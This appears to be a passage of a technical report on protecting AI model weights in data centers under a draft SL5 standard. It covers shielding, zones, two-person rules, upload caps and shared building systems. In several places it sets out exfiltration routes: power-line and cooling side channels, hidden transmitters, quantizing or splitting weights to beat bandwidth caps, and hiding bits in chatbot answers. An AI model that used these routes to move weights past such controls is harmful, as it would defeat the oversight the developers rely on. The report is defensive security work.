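A company can put the metal around each rack, around a room or around the entire building. Shielding each rack uses the least metal only when there are few racks. The table uses the last section's example of 100 racks of 100 kilowatts. It assumes racks 2.2 meters tall, a room of 12 by 15 meters with a 5-meter ceiling, and a building of 60 by 100 meters, 10 meters high. The pipe counts assume one supply pipe and one return pipe per rack, or 100-millimeter mains for the room.

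| | Each rack | One room | Whole building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal surface | About 1,040 m² | About 630 m² | About 15,000 m² |
| Shielded doors | About 200, front and back | A handful | Every entrance and loading dock |
| Coolant pipes through the metal | About 200 | About 25 | Depends on where the cooling plant stands |
| Minimum test spots under the NSA rule | About 400 | About 40 | About 900 |
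| During a repair | That rack leaks | The shield stays closed | The shield stays closed |

Shielding individual racks suits a company with few sensitive machines. With 100 racks, technicians would open a shielded door somewhere in the hall nearly every day, and someone would have to check 200 sets of contact strips. The NSA lets a manufacturer that doesn't assemble the enclosure on site test a similar sample at its own plant. That is reasonable for ordinary purchases, but against this attacker a company should test each rack after installation, since a rack can be damaged in transit or tampered with.

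A single shielded room is the better choice for a training cluster. It needs less metal and far fewer openings than separate enclosures, and staff can repair a server without breaking the shield. However, it requires an empty floor.

Shielding the whole building would let the operator rearrange everything inside it. But it would take about 24 times as much metal as shielding one room, and the shield would be part of a structure that expands in the sun and has trucks backing up to it. Most of the space inside would hold offices, pumps and corridors that don't need shielding.

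### What distance can replace

Radio waves weaken as they spread, so a large plot can replace some shielding. In open air, the field strength halves each time the distance doubles, a reduction of 6 dB. Moving the nearest possible listener from 10 meters to 100 meters reduces the signal by 20 dB. Making up the 50 dB difference between a foil room and a full NSA 94-106 room would require increasing the distance 316-fold, from 10 meters to more than 3 kilometers.

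Distance is more effective at low frequencies. Close to the source, a low-frequency magnetic field falls roughly with the cube of the distance, so the same move from 10 to 100 meters reduces it by about 60 dB. At 1 kHz, that is three times the decibel reduction that the NSA specification requires from the shield. A wide plot therefore complements a thin shield, because the metal blocks the high frequencies that travel far and distance weakens the low ones that get through.

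Government SCIFs already use distance in place of some shielding. Where distance is not enough, the government's specialist can ask for shielded floors and ceilings, filters and special doors. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* warns that a room with these additions may still not meet NSA 94-106.

Distance from the equipment protects against eavesdropping only as far out as the owner controls who and what is present. A receiver in a contractor's van in the parking lot, or one hidden in a planter, can be close enough to defeat that protection. Metal pipes, fences and power lines can also carry signals past the boundary with much less loss than open air.

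TEMPEST zones classify locations by how close an eavesdropper could get, or by how much the building and distance weaken the signal. The zone determines how much radiation the equipment may emit. NATO's scheme uses distances of about 1, 20 and 100 meters. West, in *Beyond Firewalls*, says the UK's security authorities do not require radio shielding in commercial data centers, so an ordinary operator has probably never needed to know its zone. West's employer sells shielding, so it would have little reason to play down a legal requirement.

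Thiergart and colleagues leave open which zone applies to their Red Zones. This is a serious gap for a builder, because the answer helps decide between foil and a full metal room. The draft standard refers instead to TEMPEST/1-92, a 1992 US government memorandum on laboratory tests of equipment. Much of the official guidance on how strong a leaked signal may be is classified, so a private company can measure the leakage from its racks but may not be able to find out whether it is low enough.

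### Openings for air, fiber and water

A sealed metal box with a megawatt of computers in it would overheat within minutes, so engineers let the heat out through metal tubes narrow enough to keep radio waves in. A wave dies away within a short distance in a tube that is too narrow for its wavelength. For a round tube of diameter *d* in millimeters, this happens at frequencies below about 175.8/*d* gigahertz, so a 10 mm tube blocks frequencies below about 17.6 GHz.

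A signal well below the passage's cutoff frequency *f*c loses about 32 dB for each diameter of length. Closer to the cutoff, the loss is smaller by a factor of √(1 − (*f*/*f*c)²), where *f* is the signal's frequency. For a 10 mm passage at 10 GHz, *f*/*f*c is 0.57 and the factor is 0.82, so the loss is about 26 dB per diameter. A loss of 100 dB therefore requires 100/26.3, or 3.8 diameters, which is **38 mm**. A passage sized using the 32 dB figure would be 31 mm long and provide only about 82 dB.

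A real vent is a metal honeycomb of thousands of such cells. Their small leaks add up, so designers make the cells longer than a single passage would need to be, and each extra centimeter adds 26 dB of attenuation. The honeycomb also stops anyone from pushing a storage drive through the vent, since the cells are 10 mm wide and even a microSD card is 11 mm. However, the cells don't block frequencies above 17.6 GHz, which the fast links use. Cells of 3 mm would raise the limit to about 59 GHz, but the fans would use more power.

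Optical fiber can pass through the shielding in a narrow metal tube without a filter because glass does not conduct electricity, provided the installer removes any metal reinforcement from the cable at the wall. Copper data cables would each need a filter, but a shielded rack can keep its copper links inside and use fiber for all external data links. Power lines also need filters, which NSA rates at 100 dB.

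Water-filled pipes are much harder to shield than air ducts. A pipe blocks signals below a certain frequency, and filling it with water lowers that limit by a factor of about nine, because radio waves travel about nine times more slowly in water than in air. The limit falls from 1.76 GHz to about 0.2 GHz for a 100 mm pipe, and from 17.6 GHz to about 2 GHz for a 10 mm passage. The main clocks of modern GPUs run at around 2 to 3 GHz, so a coolant pipe sized from an air-duct chart can carry signals at those frequencies out of the room. A metal pipe that passes through the shield without touching it all the way round also picks up signals on one side and radiates them on the other.

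Engineers begin by welding or soldering the pipe to the shield around its full circumference. They can then split the flow into a bundle of narrow metal tubes. A water-filled tube would need a diameter under 2 mm to block signals up to 10 GHz by its width alone, and a tube that narrow could clog. Wider tubes can work because water also absorbs the signals, by roughly 25 to 30 dB per centimeter at 10 GHz, though by less than half a decibel at 1 GHz. I roughly estimate that, with plain water, 100 tubes 10 mm in diameter and about 40 centimeters long would provide 100 dB of attenuation across the whole range, because the tubes block the low frequencies and the water absorbs the high ones. They would also carry as much water as the 100 mm pipe. An actual design would need testing with the real coolant at its working temperature.

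Another solution is to keep the cooling water from crossing the shield. A welded heat exchanger built into the shield passes heat from an inner loop to an outer one through solid metal. The inner loop runs a few degrees warmer as a result, but inspectors get a loop that never leaves the room.

### What a working hall can take

The operator of a running hall can still use fiber instead of copper for data cables that leave the sensitive area, remove abandoned wires and pipes, and keep vehicles and visitors farther away. When replacing old hardware, the operator can also install shielded racks a few at a time, if the floor can carry the extra weight and the plumbing can reach them.

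In an operating hall, crews can install foil on the walls and ceiling in stages, with dust control, but they cannot lay a metal sheet under running racks that weigh nearly two tons each. On the ground floor, leaving the slab bare may sacrifice little shielding because damp soil absorbs radio waves well, but the hall would lack a six-sided shield and could not meet NSA 94-106. On an upper floor, with a neighbor or an unguarded storeroom below, leaving the slab bare would be a poor compromise.

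Installing a full shielded room means emptying the floor. NSA also allows the metal shell only one electrical connection to the building, and when the crew disconnects it, the resistance between the shell and the building must be at least 10 million ohms. In an old hall, every bracket, pipe and anchor bolt that touches the shell breaks this rule. The coolant breaks it too, because ordinary water conducts far too well even in a plastic section of pipe, so the crew would have to measure the resistance before filling the loop. Testing the shield is also awkward because NSA prefers a transmitter inside it and a sensitive receiver outside, where neighboring servers emit electromagnetic noise.

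At an existing site, it therefore makes sense to build a new shielded room in cleared space, such as a corner freed up by denser racks. The crew can lay the floor, then test and repair the bare metal shielding before any equipment arrives.

### Whether the weights need the full specification

The SL5 draft requires its shielded racks to meet NSA 94-106, in addition to the shielding around the Red Zone. In an appendix, Thiergart and colleagues ask whether the racks need the full attenuation or whether a reduced specification would be enough.

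The argument for a reduced shielding specification is that model weights are large. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. An eavesdropper who recovered 1,000 correct bits per second from the noise would need about 250 years to collect it, and published results for weights are nowhere near that rate. A company that spends money on the last 40 dB of shielding can't spend it on vetting, inspections or software, where an attack on weights seems more likely to begin.

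Size protects only the weights, though. An encryption key may be 256 bits long, and at 1,000 bits per second it would leak in a quarter of a second. A thief who has already stolen an encrypted backup needs only the key. Research on leaking keys is much older than research on leaking weights, and Horvath and colleagues cite earlier work that targeted encryption from a distance. They also point out that when a developer adapts a model by changing a small subset of its weights, a thief who has the original needs only the changes. Prompts, outputs and research ideas are small too, and the draft standard covers them.

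I think the better argument for full shielding is that it guards against deliberate signals. Malicious software can vary a chip's workload to signal to a receiver. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers hidden channels of this general kind in data centers whose own operators may be cheating on an international agreement. A radio hidden in a server or power supply would be far worse, because it could transmit at ordinary wireless speeds and would bypass the draft's limit on outgoing bandwidth, which applies to the network cables.

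Stronger shielding can greatly slow theft by a hidden transmitter. When a signal is weak, the rate at which a receiver can extract data falls roughly in proportion to the power that arrives, and an extra 40 dB of shielding cuts that power by a factor of 10,000. If a transmitter could send out a terabyte in one day through a 60 dB shield, the same theft would take about 27 years through a 100 dB shield. Inspections and radio monitoring inside the hall might find the device before the theft is complete, but a company that expects this attacker to get something past its inspectors should not count on that.

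Older halls can use two shields in series. A rack rated at 60 dB inside a foil room rated at 50 dB provides up to 110 dB in theory, and about 50 dB when a technician opens the rack. The foil is specified only up to 1 GHz and GPU clocks run faster than that, so someone would have to measure the combination at those higher frequencies. For a new room I would specify the full 100 dB, which clamped steel panels reach when new. A company that installs foil and later needs more shielding would have to empty the floor again.

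## Separating the protected area from the rest of the data center

A shielded room still has doors for technicians and a fiber for data, and a thief would probably use one of these rather than try to intercept signals with an antenna. The SL5 draft therefore also limits who can enter, which machines can reach the weights and how fast data can leave. These limits mostly concern staffing and network design, so an operator can add them to an old hall more easily than it can add new walls. They are harder to meet when a company's machines are spread across several buildings or are in a building it doesn't own.

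### Zones and enclaves

In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the counterpart of the Red Zone is the Black Zone, which has no network path to protected information and can hold a reception desk, ordinary offices or servers for paying customers. Any terminal that can reach protected information, including a researcher's, has to be in a Red Zone. All of a company's Red Zones share the SL5 Network, which has no connection to the internet, so nobody can log in from home.

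The Weight Enclaves within that network contain the machines used to train, run or adapt the model, or to study its inner workings. An enclave is a group of machines, while a Red Zone is a physical area that can contain an enclave and a lot of other equipment.

Enclave machines run only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature, and nobody may write and run code on them interactively. Researchers, and AI models that design experiments, work in the wider SL5 Network, where they can try untested code in confined environments. They can send requests to the model in the enclave and read its answers without handling the weights. These restrictions will probably annoy people who study a model's inner workings, since they often load a model and probe it by running code line by line.

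The offices of researchers who use the protected network also have to become Red Zones, so a company needs to plan for them as well as the server room.

### Working in pairs

Only staff with the draft's highest vetting grade, SenL-5, may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Candidates for this grade fill in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances. The company interviews them and their references, and screens them again every 13 months.

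The two-person rule matters because vetting sometimes fails. Suppose 50 people hold the top grade and a foreign service has a 1 percent chance of having recruited any one of them. The chance that it has at least one recruit is about 40 percent, and the chance of at least two is about 9 percent. With 10 people, the chances are about 10 percent and 0.4 percent. The 1 percent is invented, and real recruits are not independent, since one can help find another. In this example, cutting the staff from 50 to 10 helps about as much as requiring a second person. Changing partners often also helps, because two recruits then have to wait until they share a shift.

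In a hall of 2,000 servers, one server could fail every hour, at the upper end of the failure rates that Guo and Tomlinson describe. If each repair takes an hour, a pair of cleared people has to work around the clock. Covering one post day and night takes about five employees, so the pair takes ten. When a supplier's engineer does the repair, the pair still has to be there, but only to watch. The company would do better to train its own cleared staff to swap parts, and to destroy failed drives on site instead of returning them under warranty.

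Repairs can also wait for a scheduled round. If crews go in once a day, an average of 12 servers are out of service, or 0.6 percent of the hall. With a weekly round, the average is 84, or about 4 percent. A daily round looks like the better choice because it still leaves the hall empty for most of the day, so motion detectors can guard it. The draft's requirement that two people be present "at all times" is best read as meaning that nobody may be inside alone, because a literal reading would keep the hall occupied and make the motion detectors useless.

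Thiergart and colleagues also do not specify how close the two people have to stay to each other. In a hall with 100 racks, people in different aisles can't see each other, and pulling out a drive takes seconds. *The data hall*, guidance from CPNI, the UK body that preceded NPSA, recommends tamper-evident seals on racks and cables and suggests cameras inside the racks. Builders would have to check whether such cameras are allowed, because the SL5 draft bans cameras from Red Zones, though the rule was written for conferencing equipment.

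### A cap on outgoing data

Escorts don't stop an intruder who comes in through the network. To slow such an intruder, the draft relies on the large size of the weights. Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps the rate at which data can leave, so the time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the cap. At 1 megabyte (10⁶ bytes) per second, copying a 10-terabyte (10¹³-byte) model takes 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Over an uncapped line of 100 gigabits per second, it takes about 13 minutes.

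The bandwidth cap works even if an intruder controls every server in the enclave and nobody has noticed. It has to be in hardware, since an intruder could change a setting on a router. A crude version is a network port that cannot run faster than the cap. An old 10-megabit port carries at most 1.25 megabytes per second, so copying out the same model would take 93 days.

A thief can shorten the 116 days by shrinking the file first. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 usually makes a model only slightly worse, and it cuts the time to 29 days. If three enclaves hold the same model and the thief controls all of them, each has to leak only a third, and the time falls to under 10 days. A company should therefore set one cap for all copies of a model combined. It also has to cap every cable. IAPS lists the management network, which administrators use to control the servers, as a separate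 route for stealing weights.

Regularly replacing the model gives limited protection because a new version often differs only slightly from the old one. *Delta Weight Sync*, part of the documentation for Slime, a program that trains models by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), describes sending only the weights that changed in the latest training step. For a model with 355 billion weights, this update is about 5 gigabytes. A thief who already had the old version could copy the update out through the 1-megabyte-per-second cap in under an hour and a half.

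The cap leaves plenty of room for text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows 17 bits per uncompressed token and cites a speed of about 1,000 tokens per second for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, apparently on 16 GPUs. At that speed, 1 megabyte per second would carry all the text that about 7,500 GPUs could generate. Newer chips generate text faster, but a laboratory can also keep most of the output inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, or sending out summaries of results.

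The cap applies only to outgoing data, so training data and code can enter at full speed. A company could bring data in through a data diode, a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction, as in the design in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026).

### When the cap fails

Thiergart and colleagues assume that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. This is probably true for a laboratory that uses its best model internally, but it may not be true for a popular chatbot.

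Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), an early argument for upload caps, cites a claim by OpenAI's chief executive that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. That is roughly 130 billion tokens, or 280 gigabytes at 17 bits per token. A cap high enough to allow this traffic would also let out a 10-terabyte model in about 35 days and a 1-terabyte model in less than four. Usage has surely grown since then. Greenblatt put the chance that a cap could cheaply force thieves to break in physically at about 25 percent, and the chance that it would at least be a useful line of defense at about 60 percent. He later became somewhat less optimistic because companies had started to favor smaller models, though he noted that users don't need to receive the models' reasoning.

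*Defending against model weight exfiltration* calls restricting inference outputs infeasible because a public-facing server has to send out so much data. A thief can't easily use all of that traffic, though, because customers would notice if their answers turned into gibberish. The thief has to hide a few bits in each plausible answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching every message that leaves the server to a request that came in. Combining this with checks that the model would have written the answer leaves the thief much less room to hide data.

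The company could also lower the cap by compressing the legitimate output. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers briefly and then encoded them with the help of a smaller model, which cut the text to about 3 percent of its original size. If that worked for all of the chatbot's output, 100 billion words a day would shrink from roughly 600 gigabytes to 18, and copying 10 terabytes at that rate would take about a year and a half.

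Their more extreme method sends only ten yes-or-no answers from a large model to a small one outside the protected area. On easier tests, the small model then solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that previously only stronger models had solved. But when the small model answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on most of the eight test sets and better on one or two. Much of the gain therefore came from giving the small model a second attempt, and the method isn't yet a substitute for sending the answer.

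No cap can protect secrets as small as an encryption key or stop an intruder from using the model where it is. Because larger transfers have to travel on physical media, there is also an approved way to carry a whole model out of the building. Two other rules in the draft therefore matter as much as the cap. Two people, at least one of them with the top grade, must authorize sensitive operations on the weights, and the drives must be encrypted.

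If the same model serves the public from one enclave and researchers from another, its weights are only as well protected as the looser of the two caps allows. A company would therefore get the most from this defense by using its strongest model only internally until a less valuable version is ready for customers.

### Lines between buildings

A laboratory with researchers in one city and servers in another needs a network connection between them. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryptors from different manufacturers, in series, at each connection between facilities. The second device encrypts the output of the first, so a spy agency that has found or planted a flaw in one product still has to break the other.

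When encryptors are connected in series, the failure of any one cuts the line. If a line needs four encryptors and each works 99.9 percent of the time, the line will be down about 35 hours a year. A company can install spare sets, but Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to arrange them so that a failed device always blocks traffic instead of letting it through unencrypted. They are also unsure whether any long-distance line can be safe from this attacker, even with several encryptors. US agencies and their contractors can buy encryptors that the NSA has certified to a higher standard, but a private company can't get them without government help.

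The draft also requires a protected distribution system, a hardened conduit with alarms that detect tampering, for enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone. The government requires this only for unencrypted traffic, while the SL5 draft requires it for encrypted traffic too. On a private campus, a crew can bury such a conduit between two halls. Across a public road, the company needs permission to dig and has to guard a trench that it doesn't own. Between cities, a conduit is impractical, and the draft's overview mentions conduits only for nearby connections. Presumably the enclave passes its output to the wider SL5 Network inside the Red Zone, and the encryptors protect it from there, but the draft does not specify this.

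### Clusters in several buildings

The rule that each Weight Enclave must fit within one facility matters most for training. During training, a cluster's chips constantly exchange gradients, which are corrections to the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a group of 128 GPUs needs 131 gigabytes per second of this traffic in each direction. Sending one second's worth through a cap of 1 megabyte per second would take a day and a half.

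Suppose a company trains on three existing halls of 30 megawatts each, linked by fast fiber. If each hall becomes its own enclave, the company can no longer train one model on all 90 megawatts. It could still run a finished model in all three halls, since a courier has to deliver the weights only once.

Thiergart and colleagues do not say whether neighboring buildings joined by an alarmed conduit can count as one "facility". If they can, the engineering looks manageable, because 131 gigabytes per second would fit on about eleven 100-gigabit links, though a large cluster may need many more. If they can't, even a modern campus that spreads its training over several halls would break the rule. A company with such a campus should get an answer before spending money on walls.

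Some training methods need much less communication. In DiLoCo, described in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, each group of chips trains by itself and exchanges results only occasionally, for example every 100 steps. This would cut communication from 131 gigabytes per second to about 1.3, which is still 1,300 times the cap.

Couriers could carry more data than the capped line, since delivering 10 terabytes a day is equivalent to 116 megabytes per second. The SL5 draft mentions daily exchanges on physical media as a speculative option for reinforcement learning. But if a training step takes 20 seconds, a daily exchange happens only once every 4,300 steps, far less often than in the DiLoCo example. The groups' copies of the model might diverge too much to combine well, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across sites may be infeasible.

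### Other people's buildings

Everything so far assumes that the company controls the building. In a colocation data center, it controls only a cage, a suite or at most a floor. Shah and Feldman (2026) report in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers and about a fifth of its computing capacity.

Shah, a former US Commerce Department official, and Feldman warn that a Chinese company could rent the rack next to an American AI developer's, and that landlords rarely disclose who their tenants are. Short-term contractors constantly swap servers in these shared halls, and any of them could plant a device. A US rule from January 2025 would have made companies keep weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but it is no longer in effect, and it would not have kept a hostile tenant out of the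 room. Shah and Feldman are arguing for tighter regulation, but they do not cite a case of weights stolen by a neighboring tenant or a contractor.

Under the SL5 draft, a neighbor's hall could in principle count as a Black Zone, since no network connects it to the protected hall. But the draft also calls for controlled layers around the Red Zone, and a tenant can't control a corridor that other tenants use. CPNI advises tenants to treat the edge of their own space as their security perimeter, because that is where they can first detect an intruder.

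The landlord's staff also need access to maintain the cooling, power and fire alarms, and in an emergency they may not wait for an escort. CPNI recommends agreeing with the operator beforehand on what happens in a fire, a power cut or planned maintenance, and placing building services equipment outside the hall so that technicians rarely have to enter. The tenant can write this into the contract, but a landlord who can't enter part of the building may ask for more money or decline.

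Landlords can also refuse alterations. Commercial leases normally require the owner's consent for structural work, and often require the tenant to remove it when the lease ends. A shielded room adds weight, gets in the way of shared pipes and may require a shutdown that affects other tenants. With vacancies near zero, as Shah and Feldman report, an owner can easily find a tenant who doesn't want such alterations.

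SF Compute's *Colo Requirements* (2026) is an example of what such a customer asks for. SF Compute rents out GPU clusters, and it wants badge readers, visitor logs, a secure entrance vestibule and the usual certificates. It lists a dedicated cage and a perimeter fence as nice to have. It requires two 100-gigabit connections and no restrictions on outgoing data, and the two connections together could carry out a 10-terabyte model in under seven minutes. These requirements are reasonable for its business, but a building chosen to meet them may suit an SL5 tenant badly. SF Compute's typical lease of about five years is also a short time to recover the cost of a shielded room.

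A building that belongs entirely to a cloud company is much more promising. The company can approve its own construction work, hire the guards and decide who works there. Other customers may have data on the servers, but they don't enter the building. The company can also move their data to a hall elsewhere and give the AI developer the whole building.

Cloud companies usually administer many sites from one central system, but a Red Zone can't connect to it. The provider would have to run the protected hall with separate tools and staff, and lose some of the savings that make cloud computing cheap. The developer and the provider also have to agree on whose security chief accredits the hall and whose employees hold the top vetting grade. If both companies need cleared people, a spy has more people to try to recruit.

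### How separate an enclave must be

Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, its own room or its own building. This may be the open question in the draft that affects an upgrade the most.

| Required separation | What the company has to provide | Prospects for an existing site |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | Locked, shielded racks in a Red Zone that also holds other machines on the SL5 Network | Good for running models and for small research clusters |
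| Room | A separate enclosure with its own doors and entry rules | Possible, but crews have to clear floor space first |
| Building | A building with no other use | Very poor in colocation; possible for an owner who can move everyone else out |

Government practice offers some support for separation by rack. STIG Viewer's *Traditional Security Checklist* (2026), a US defense checklist, requires classified network equipment to be under guard or in a locked security container when no authorized person is watching it. But the checklist covers SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for information up to the Secret level, and the SL5 draft addresses a tougher threat. A security container is also much easier to build for a network switch than for a rack that gives off 100 kilowatts of heat.

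The weakness of rack-level separation is that the cap on outgoing data works only if there is no other way out. When enclave racks stand beside ordinary machines on the SL5 Network, someone can connect the two with a fiber in seconds, and staff might not notice one extra cable among thousands. At 100 gigabits per second, the 10-terabyte model would cross in 13 minutes. It would still be inside a Red Zone, but on machines that run untested code and that many more people use.

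A separate room makes it much harder to run a hidden cable to the protected equipment, because the cable would have to pass through a wall that inspectors check. It also reduces the number of people who work near the weights. A separate building adds distance from neighbors and makes hidden connections easier to find, but it does little about malicious software or staff recruited by an attacker, which seem more likely ways for an attack to begin.

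A room is therefore probably the right level at which to separate the protected area, at least for preventing theft. The choice between rack and room matters much more for inference than for large training clusters, because a single modern rack can hold a 10-terabyte model in its accelerators' memory, while a large training cluster fills a hall anyway. A company that has to start before the question is settled could build a secure room, which would also satisfy a rack-level rule, in a building it could later clear of other uses. If the room were in a rented suite, a rule requiring a separate building would make the whole investment worthless.

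## Shared power, cooling, fire protection and building controls

A secure room in an ordinary data center runs on the building's electricity and chilled water. Its fire alarm probably reports to a panel elsewhere in the building, and a contractor in another city may be able to adjust its cooling. Wires and pipes can carry information out of the room, and anyone who controls the power or cooling can stop the computers without going near them.

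In this example, a building has four 10-megawatt halls that share one chilled-water plant and one bank of backup diesel generators. The owner wants to convert one hall to SL5, with the 100 racks of 100 kilowatts each from the earlier examples, and keep ordinary customers in the other three.

Thiergart and colleagues require dedicated power conditioning for a Red Zone, and any pipe, duct or cable that crosses its wall must not weaken it. Their draft leaves open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression shared between distributed Red Zones. As worded, that question doesn't cover a Red Zone that shares these systems with ordinary halls, as it would in this building, so the owner has to work out how to isolate them on their own.

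### Electricity

The ripples that working chips leave on the power line also reach nearby wiring, where someone with a probe can record them. In 2018, Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University wrote malware that varied a processor's workload to send data this way. They read up to 1,000 bits per second from the computer's own power cable and 10 bits per second from the building's electrical panel. At the lower rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take 26 seconds, and a terabyte of model weights about 25,000 years. They tested ordinary computers. In a large hall, other machines would add noise, but malware controlling many servers could send a stronger signal.

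A power-line filter has coils in line with the cable and capacitors that connect the cable to the metal shield. The coils pass the slow 50 or 60 Hz supply current but resist fast changes, and the capacitors divert those changes into the shield. Every wire, including the neutral, needs a filter. The servers also need to be in a shielded room, because otherwise their signals radiate past the filters and get back onto the cables outside.

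A 10-megawatt room supplied at 415 volts draws about 14,000 amperes per phase, so it needs 35 filters per phase if each filter handles 400 amperes. A shielding specification from WBDG, an online library of US building criteria, includes tests of overload, harmonic distortion and current sharing. Current sharing matters most here because a filter that takes more than its share of the load can overheat.

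Filters do not hide slow changes in power draw. A training cluster's draw can rise and fall with every training step, so someone watching the building's meters could still tell when a run starts and how long each step takes. Batteries can smooth out these changes by charging and discharging to keep the building's draw constant. The fast energy storage that ASHRAE recommends for handling power surges could do part of this smoothing.

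If the secure hall has its own transformer, it no longer shares a low-voltage circuit with outlets in neighboring halls. A transformer passes power between two coils through a magnetic field, with no direct connection between them. It weakens fast signals but lets slow ones through, so it works best alongside filters and batteries. NPSA's *Data hall risks for owners* recommends both separating and filtering the power of secure and insecure systems. The engineering firm GHT reports that TEMPEST rules often lead to isolated power distribution and filtered supplies in SCIFs.

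Shared building systems are easier to use for sabotage than for eavesdropping. *Data center security* (Ascierto and Traver, 2021), a report from the advisory company Uptime Institute, estimates that at least 90 percent of battery backup units above about 50 kilowatts have network addresses and allow remote management. Even if the manufacturer has blocked remote shutdown, an intruder may be able to change another setting that cuts the power. The operator can unplug those network connections now without an outage. The hall's locks and alarms also need their own batteries, because a power cut would otherwise make it easier to break in.

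Generators are harder to divide because each separate group needs its own spares. Suppose a building has four halls, each needing 12.5 megawatts including cooling, and each generator supplies 2.5 megawatts. The building needs 20 generators plus two spares. If the secure hall gets its own set with two spares, it needs seven generators and the other three halls need 17, which raises the total from 22 to 24.

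The shared generators are more reliable for the secure hall than the dedicated set if their controller cuts off the ordinary halls first and nobody tampers with it. If each generator independently has a 2 percent chance of failing to start, the shared set falls short of full load in about 0.9 percent of grid failures, and the dedicated set in about 0.03 percent. But with the ordinary halls cut off first, the secure hall loses power only when at least 18 of the 22 shared generators fail.

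### Cooling water and air

Malware could send data out of a hall by varying its computing load, which changes the temperature of the cooling water. Removing 10 megawatts with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius takes about 240 liters per second. If the load falls by a tenth at the same flow, the water returns a degree cooler, and the cooling plant's operators can see the change. At one bit per minute, which is only a guess at what the pipes would allow, sending a 256-bit key would take a little over four hours. The key would have to be valuable and long-lived to justify the effort, but a laboratory should probably keep detailed temperature records away from outside contractors.

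Loss of cooling is a much bigger concern. In August 2023 a dip in grid voltage tripped the chillers at a Microsoft data center near Sydney, and too few staff were on site to restart them in time. That April, a cooling pipe leaked in a Paris building that Google shared with other occupants. The water reached a battery room and started a fire that took Google's services there offline. Both were accidents, but a saboteur who reached the same pipes or breakers could do similar damage without entering the secure hall.

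Guo and Tomlinson also list power and heat attacks among the risks of shared data centers. For example, a hostile customer in an ordinary hall could run heavy workloads on a hot day to overload the shared cooling plant.

Connecting two water loops only through a heat exchanger keeps signals from leaving through the pipes and also protects against some sabotage. Anything a saboteur adds to the building's water, such as grit that would clog the fine channels over the chips, stays out of the racks. If the inner loop, which cools the racks, runs at higher pressure, a leak in the exchanger pushes clean coolant out instead of drawing dirty water in, and the falling coolant level triggers an alarm. Halls with liquid-cooled racks usually have these exchangers already, in cabinets that also hold the pumps. The owner has to move those cabinets inside the secure area or set the exchanger in that area's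 wall.

The hall still depends on the shared chillers, but a tank of chilled water can cool it briefly if they fail. A tank of 72,000 liters, the volume of a cube just over 4 meters on a side, would cool the full load for five minutes if the pumps run on batteries. That is usually enough time to save a checkpoint and shut down cleanly.

Liquid cooling leaves 1 to 3 megawatts of heat in the air here. Coolers inside the hall can pass that heat to the water and recirculate the same air, so the hall needs only a small duct for fresh air. *UFC 4-171-05*, the US military's design rules for training centers, calls for a SCIF's air-conditioning equipment to be separate from the rest of the building's. Ducts serving neighboring spaces are not allowed above the SCIF's ceiling, so the crew may have to reroute them first.

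### Fire detection and suppression

A fire system connects the hall to the rest of the building with alarm wiring, water pipes and sometimes pipes for fire-extinguishing gas. An alarm can also bring in unvetted firefighters, who will not wait for two vetted escorts.

A false alarm empties the hall, and it may release doors and shut down equipment. NPSA therefore advises against connected devices such as wireless smoke detectors, which an attacker could trigger to help with a second attack. The SL5 draft also bans wireless devices from Red Zones. The noise of a gas fire-suppression discharge can damage equipment even without an attack. In September 2016, a test at ING Bank's data center in Bucharest damaged dozens of hard drives this way and interrupted banking services for about ten hours.

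The secure hall can have its own alarm panel, detectors and gas cylinders. Its panel still needs to alert the rest of the building to a fire in the hall, and the building's alarm system needs to alert people in the hall to a fire next door. One relay in each direction can carry these signals. A relay is a switch that is either open or closed, so it is much easier to inspect than a network link, although malware on the panel could still send a few bits by opening and closing it.

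Sprinklers can share the building's water supply. In a pre-action system, the pipes above the racks stay empty until a detector opens a valve, and water comes out only if heat has also opened a sprinkler head. A hacker who triggers the alarm would therefore fill the pipes but not release water onto the servers.

Even a secure fire alarm panel can't stop a saboteur from starting a real fire. Exits have to open in a fire, so guards need a fixed place outside to gather, count and search everyone who leaves. After an evacuation, the company should treat the hall as if strangers had been alone in it, and inspect seals, cables and racks before restarting.

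An installer can mount and test a new fire panel beside the old one while the servers run. Switching to the new panel takes perhaps a few hours. If the fire authority agrees, staff can patrol the hall and watch for fire during that time.

### Building control software

Building control systems connect almost all the equipment described above. They read temperatures, open valves, start pumps and often run the door locks. NPSA's *Adopting a security-minded approach to building automation and control systems (BACS)* (2023) sorts the possible harm into four groups: the system fails, its operators lose control of it, an attacker manipulates it, or an attacker uses it to enter the building or gather information about it. These can combine, as when an attacker falsifies sensor readings until equipment overheats while locking the operators out of their screens.

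NPSA also describes how an intruder can move from one system to another. If the energy software reads the door system to find out which rooms are empty, an intruder in the energy software may be able to change who can open a door. Suppliers collect data from their machines over remote connections, and visiting maintenance staff usually get little scrutiny. The equipment also outlasts its software support, so owners sometimes keep it running with second-hand parts of unknown origin.

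Ascierto and Traver describe a demonstration in which the security firm Phobos Group found more than 98,000 industrial control systems exposed on the internet. Phobos used the factory password to log in to the controls of a widely used brand of data center cooling unit. An attacker could have changed the temperature settings and the alarms.

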